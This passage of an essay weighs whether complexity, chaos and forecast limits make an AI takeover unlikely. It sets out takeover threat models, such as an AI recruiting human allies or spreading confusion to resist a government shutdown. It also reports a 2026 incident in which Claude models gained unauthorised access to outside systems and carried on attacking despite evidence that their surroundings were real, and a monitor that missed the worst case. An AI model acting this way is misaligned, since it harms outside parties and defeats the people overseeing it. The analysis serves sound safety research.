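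Weather forecasting is the best-known practical case. The paper cites researchers who think local forecasts will never extend beyond 15 or 16 days, however good the data. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in the compute used for weather prediction had brought only linear gains in performance. Within that limit, a small gain can still matter a great deal, for instance to a city that needs three days to evacuate before a hurricane.

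Many plans also do not require an exact long-range forecast. The object in the example always stays between −2 and 2, and a planner can rely on that indefinitely. A forecaster can also correct its forecast by measuring the position again every ten steps. If each measurement has an error of one ten-billionth of a metre, the error typically grows about 250-fold, to 25 billionths of a metre, before the next measurement replaces it.

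Steering a chaotic system can be easier than predicting it, because the instability gives small pushes large effects. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a saying that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." In the example, an object at about −0.966 stays there, because squaring −0.966 and subtracting 1.9 gives −0.966 again. If an object starts a thousandth of a metre off and is left alone, it drifts away within about ten steps, because its distance from that point nearly doubles each time. But someone who watches the object and can push it by two thousandths of a metre at each step can keep it there indefinitely.

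Control of this kind requires access to the system, which a machine may not have. In an online discussion of chaotic systems, Branwen, writing as gwern, added that if AIs cannot control such a system, people could hardly use it to protect themselves from AIs. A critic answered that this is compatible with Naam's view that machines and people are equally powerful. The critic is right that a shared limit gives machines no advantage, but since it gives people no advantage either, chaos alone does not protect them.

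### Engineers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), apply the idea of a forecast horizon to power. They expect AI to surpass people in many fields, including hacking and parts of science. But they distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, from long-term ones, such as leading a company for ten years. People can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but they may need years to find out whether a company's strategy works. Barak and Edelman think the world is so unpredictable that intelligence brings smaller returns as plans get longer. An AI might be a far better engineer than a human, but it would have little or no advantage as a chief executive.

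On this view, an AI with long-term goals would have to compete with people who had short-term AI tools. For example, people could use those tools to write mathematically proven secure software, which would protect them against human attackers too.

Barak and Edelman support their view with the Swedish army's intelligence tests of recruits. Men who became doctors had scored 1.2 standard deviations above the average, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 above it and mayors 0.6. About one man in five scores as high as the average chief executive of such a company. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

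This is reasonable evidence that intelligence is only one of the things that make a successful leader. It is weaker evidence about machines, because the scores cover only the human range, and no recruit could read every document in a large company or work as a thousand copies at once.

Barak and Edelman also argue that long plans are hard to learn. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6% of attempts at a hundred-step plan reach the reward, so a system that learns only from the final result gets very little information. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which is impossible in real life. However, many long plans consist of shorter tasks that each have their own result. A system seeking influence could learn separately how to earn money, find flaws in software and win people's trust.

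One reader objected that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does. They don't have to show this, because they claim only that a takeover is unlikely. A bigger problem is that their argument depends on people having AI tools they can trust. If the tools are copies of the system that is seeking power, or share its faults, they may not help people against it.

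### Small advantages in a contest

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* also tests diminishing returns in chess. The program Stockfish played against itself for 20 moves at a time to produce 100 different positions. It then chose a move in each position under a series of search limits, each double the last. The paper compared these choices with the three best moves from a search of $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) positions, which took about four hours.

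Searching $2^{30}$ positions took 128 times as much work as searching $2^{23}$ but was no more likely to produce one of those moves. Beyond about $2^{19}$ positions, each doubling changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time. The paper concludes that very large increases in search bring modest gains.

But according to the paper, a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of the games. Stockfish's changed moves may not all have been improvements, so the experiment does not show that each doubling has this effect. Still, search could have diminishing returns in move quality but large returns in victories.

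In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen examines the complexity argument one premise at a time. The first premise is that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse. Branwen replies that this describes the worst cases, and that an agent can often change the problem. A warehouse robot with poor vision can follow lines or barcodes on the floor. Spies who cannot break a cipher can tamper with a computer before its owner receives it.

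The next premises are that hard problems are solvable only when small, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. But complexity theory leaves out constant factors, such as one computer being a thousand times faster than another. Two agents can face the same exponential growth in solving time while one finishes in an hour and the other in six weeks. If they are competing for the same prize, that lead matters even though neither could have solved a problem twice the size.

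Scott Aaronson remarks that robots would only need better imperfect heuristics than ours. A defender of the case against a near-term takeover therefore has to argue that machines' heuristics will not become better than ours in the areas that bring power, rather than rely on machines being imperfect. Aaronson adds that a proof of P = NP would not guarantee a robot uprising.

The fourth premise is that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards. Branwen answers that in a contest, a small lead can win everything. In 2016, chess ratings implied that the program Komodo would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his best. If we count that as a 94% chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. A player who wins 65% of games would win a five-game match 76% of the time and a 101-game match more than 99% of the time.

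Branwen replies to the fifth premise, that small rewards have small long-term effects, by arguing that small advantages also accumulate within a single project. If any blunder ruins a 200-step plan, an agent that blunders on 1% of steps is more than seven times as likely to complete it as one that blunders on 2%.

Evolution offers a larger example. A human has 86 billion neurons, about 113 times as many as a cat's 760 million. Branwen doubts that people are anywhere near 113 times as intelligent, and thinks that larger brains have brought diminishing returns throughout evolution. Yet people went to the moon and drove many other species to extinction. This suggests that the return on each extra neuron is a poor guide to power, although Barak and Edelman point out that much of our advantage over other animals comes from language and shared knowledge. Machines can already use most of that knowledge.

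Finally, the argument assumes that if one AI has little effect, all of them together will have little effect. Branwen objects that programs are easy to copy. Producing a human Go champion takes millions of children and more than 15 years of training, but anyone with the files can copy AlphaZero to another computer. Even if each copy were no more intelligent than a person, a large number of them could still change society.

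### Access and time

Some of these replies assume part of what they need to prove. *Complexity no Bar to AI* calls extra resources "always an option for a powerful agent" and asks how intelligent an AI could be if it could not get out of a single computer. This assumes that intelligence brings power, which is the point in dispute. A highly intelligent AI may still be unable to get out of the computer it runs on. Copies need chips, which belong to somebody else, and the owner can switch them off.

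The comparison with chess has a similar weakness. In chess, both players start with equal pieces, and neither can call on allies or change the rules, but people start with almost all the world's factories, weapons and legal authority. An amateur can beat the best chess program if given a large enough handicap. Winnings also compound only if the winner can reinvest them and its rivals do not unite against it.

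Companies, though, give machines access to resources to make them useful, so a machine may not need to be clever to get it. An agent that manages a company's software, for example, needs permission to change that software. Whether machines gain resources therefore depends less on computational complexity than on what people choose to connect and how well they guard it.

A better argument for the defender is that gathering information takes time. No amount of thought can recover information that the available evidence does not contain. After a week of conversation with someone, an AI might work out their age, first language and education, but probably not the name of the childhood cat they use as a password. It would have to ask, look for records or find another way in. New technologies likewise require experiments, because approximate calculations go wrong and real materials contain unknown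 impurities.

Limits on calculation can make people safer by forcing a machine to experiment in the world, which takes time and may attract attention. If a secret plan has ten steps and each has a 10% chance of exposing it, the plan stays secret only 35% of the time. Stories in which an AI thinks for an afternoon and then carries out a flawless plan on the first attempt leave out this delay and risk of exposure.

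But a machine could choose a plan that needs no new science, such as a political one. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that an AI could "recruit human allies" or play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the AI could spread confusion about whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame for the crisis. People have gained power by such methods throughout history, without anything like an exhaustive search.

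Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with manipulation, since an adult's greater intelligence is little help in getting a toy from a child. Their example is a fair warning against assuming that a clever enough machine could persuade anyone of anything. But a manipulator needs to persuade only some people, and it can look for those who already want what it offers. AI systems may also gain some power without deception, since companies and governments could hand over more and more decisions to systems that make them well.

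### Systems that ignore the evidence

A system that keeps missing important facts should fail at any long and difficult plan, which gives a defender some reason to hope that machines will be too bad at relevance to be dangerous. But missing a fact can also make a system more harmful. Dennett's first robot, for example, pulled the bomb out of the room because it had not worked out what its action would do.

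In September 2026, Anthropic described a real case in which several Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly.

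In the most serious case, Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise the evidence by showing individual pieces of it, without the preceding context, to other copies of the model. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model could therefore recognise relevant facts, but during the task it interpreted them in a way that allowed it to continue. When researchers made the evidence clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

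Better judgement of relevance might have prevented some of the harm. Another of the models stopped its attack when it recognised that its surroundings were real, although it carried on in most of the reruns. But the facts a system finds also have to affect what it does. A machine that reliably identified everything relevant to its task could be more dangerous if it gave no weight to the people it might hurt.

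These incidents were far from a takeover. Anthropic found no coordination between copies, no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to hide evidence. A takeover would require much more consistent judgement, and a system that misreads its surroundings would probably make mistakes that people could notice.

But people have to look in the right place. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January incident that the company discovered in August. When researchers later tested a new kind of monitor on the transcripts, it missed the most serious case because the model's reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated. Poor judgement of relevance is therefore an unreliable safeguard, and it may not last, since companies are working hard to improve that judgement.

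### Forecasts of timing

Complexity theory doesn't predict when a takeover might happen, so claims about the near term rest on forecasts. Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began the Toronto lectures by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate for the coming year. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he puts the risk over three years close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps.

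In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano separately estimates a one in three chance that, unless development slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If a takeover next year would require such a system, the two estimates together imply about a 30% chance that the system would take over once it existed. So even Christiano distinguishes between being able to take over and actually doing so.

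This forecast depends less on compute than on better methods. Christiano wants companies to pause work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He believes that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have little chance of controlling. If that is right, a shortage of new chips would offer limited protection. Christiano's record makes his warning harder to dismiss. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in relatively gradual progress. But these are personal judgements, and no calculation shows that 10% is a better estimate than 1% or 30%.

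Older surveys of AI researchers gave later dates, though for human-level AI and not for a takeover. Thorstad cites two from 2016. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median answer was a 50% chance within 40 years and a 90% chance within 100, although the question's framing affected the answers somewhat. In Müller and Bostrom's survey of the most-cited researchers, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. Walsh made a similar forecast in 2016. All three are now a decade old, so they are weak evidence about how soon today's systems could become dangerous.

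Human-level AI is defined by performance rather than by an amount of compute. People who chose a late date for it may have expected a shortage of chips, ideas or good training data, and we cannot tell which from the median date. That date is also a poor guide to when a takeover might happen, because an AI could be dangerous before it matched people at everything, or remain under control even after surpassing them at everything.
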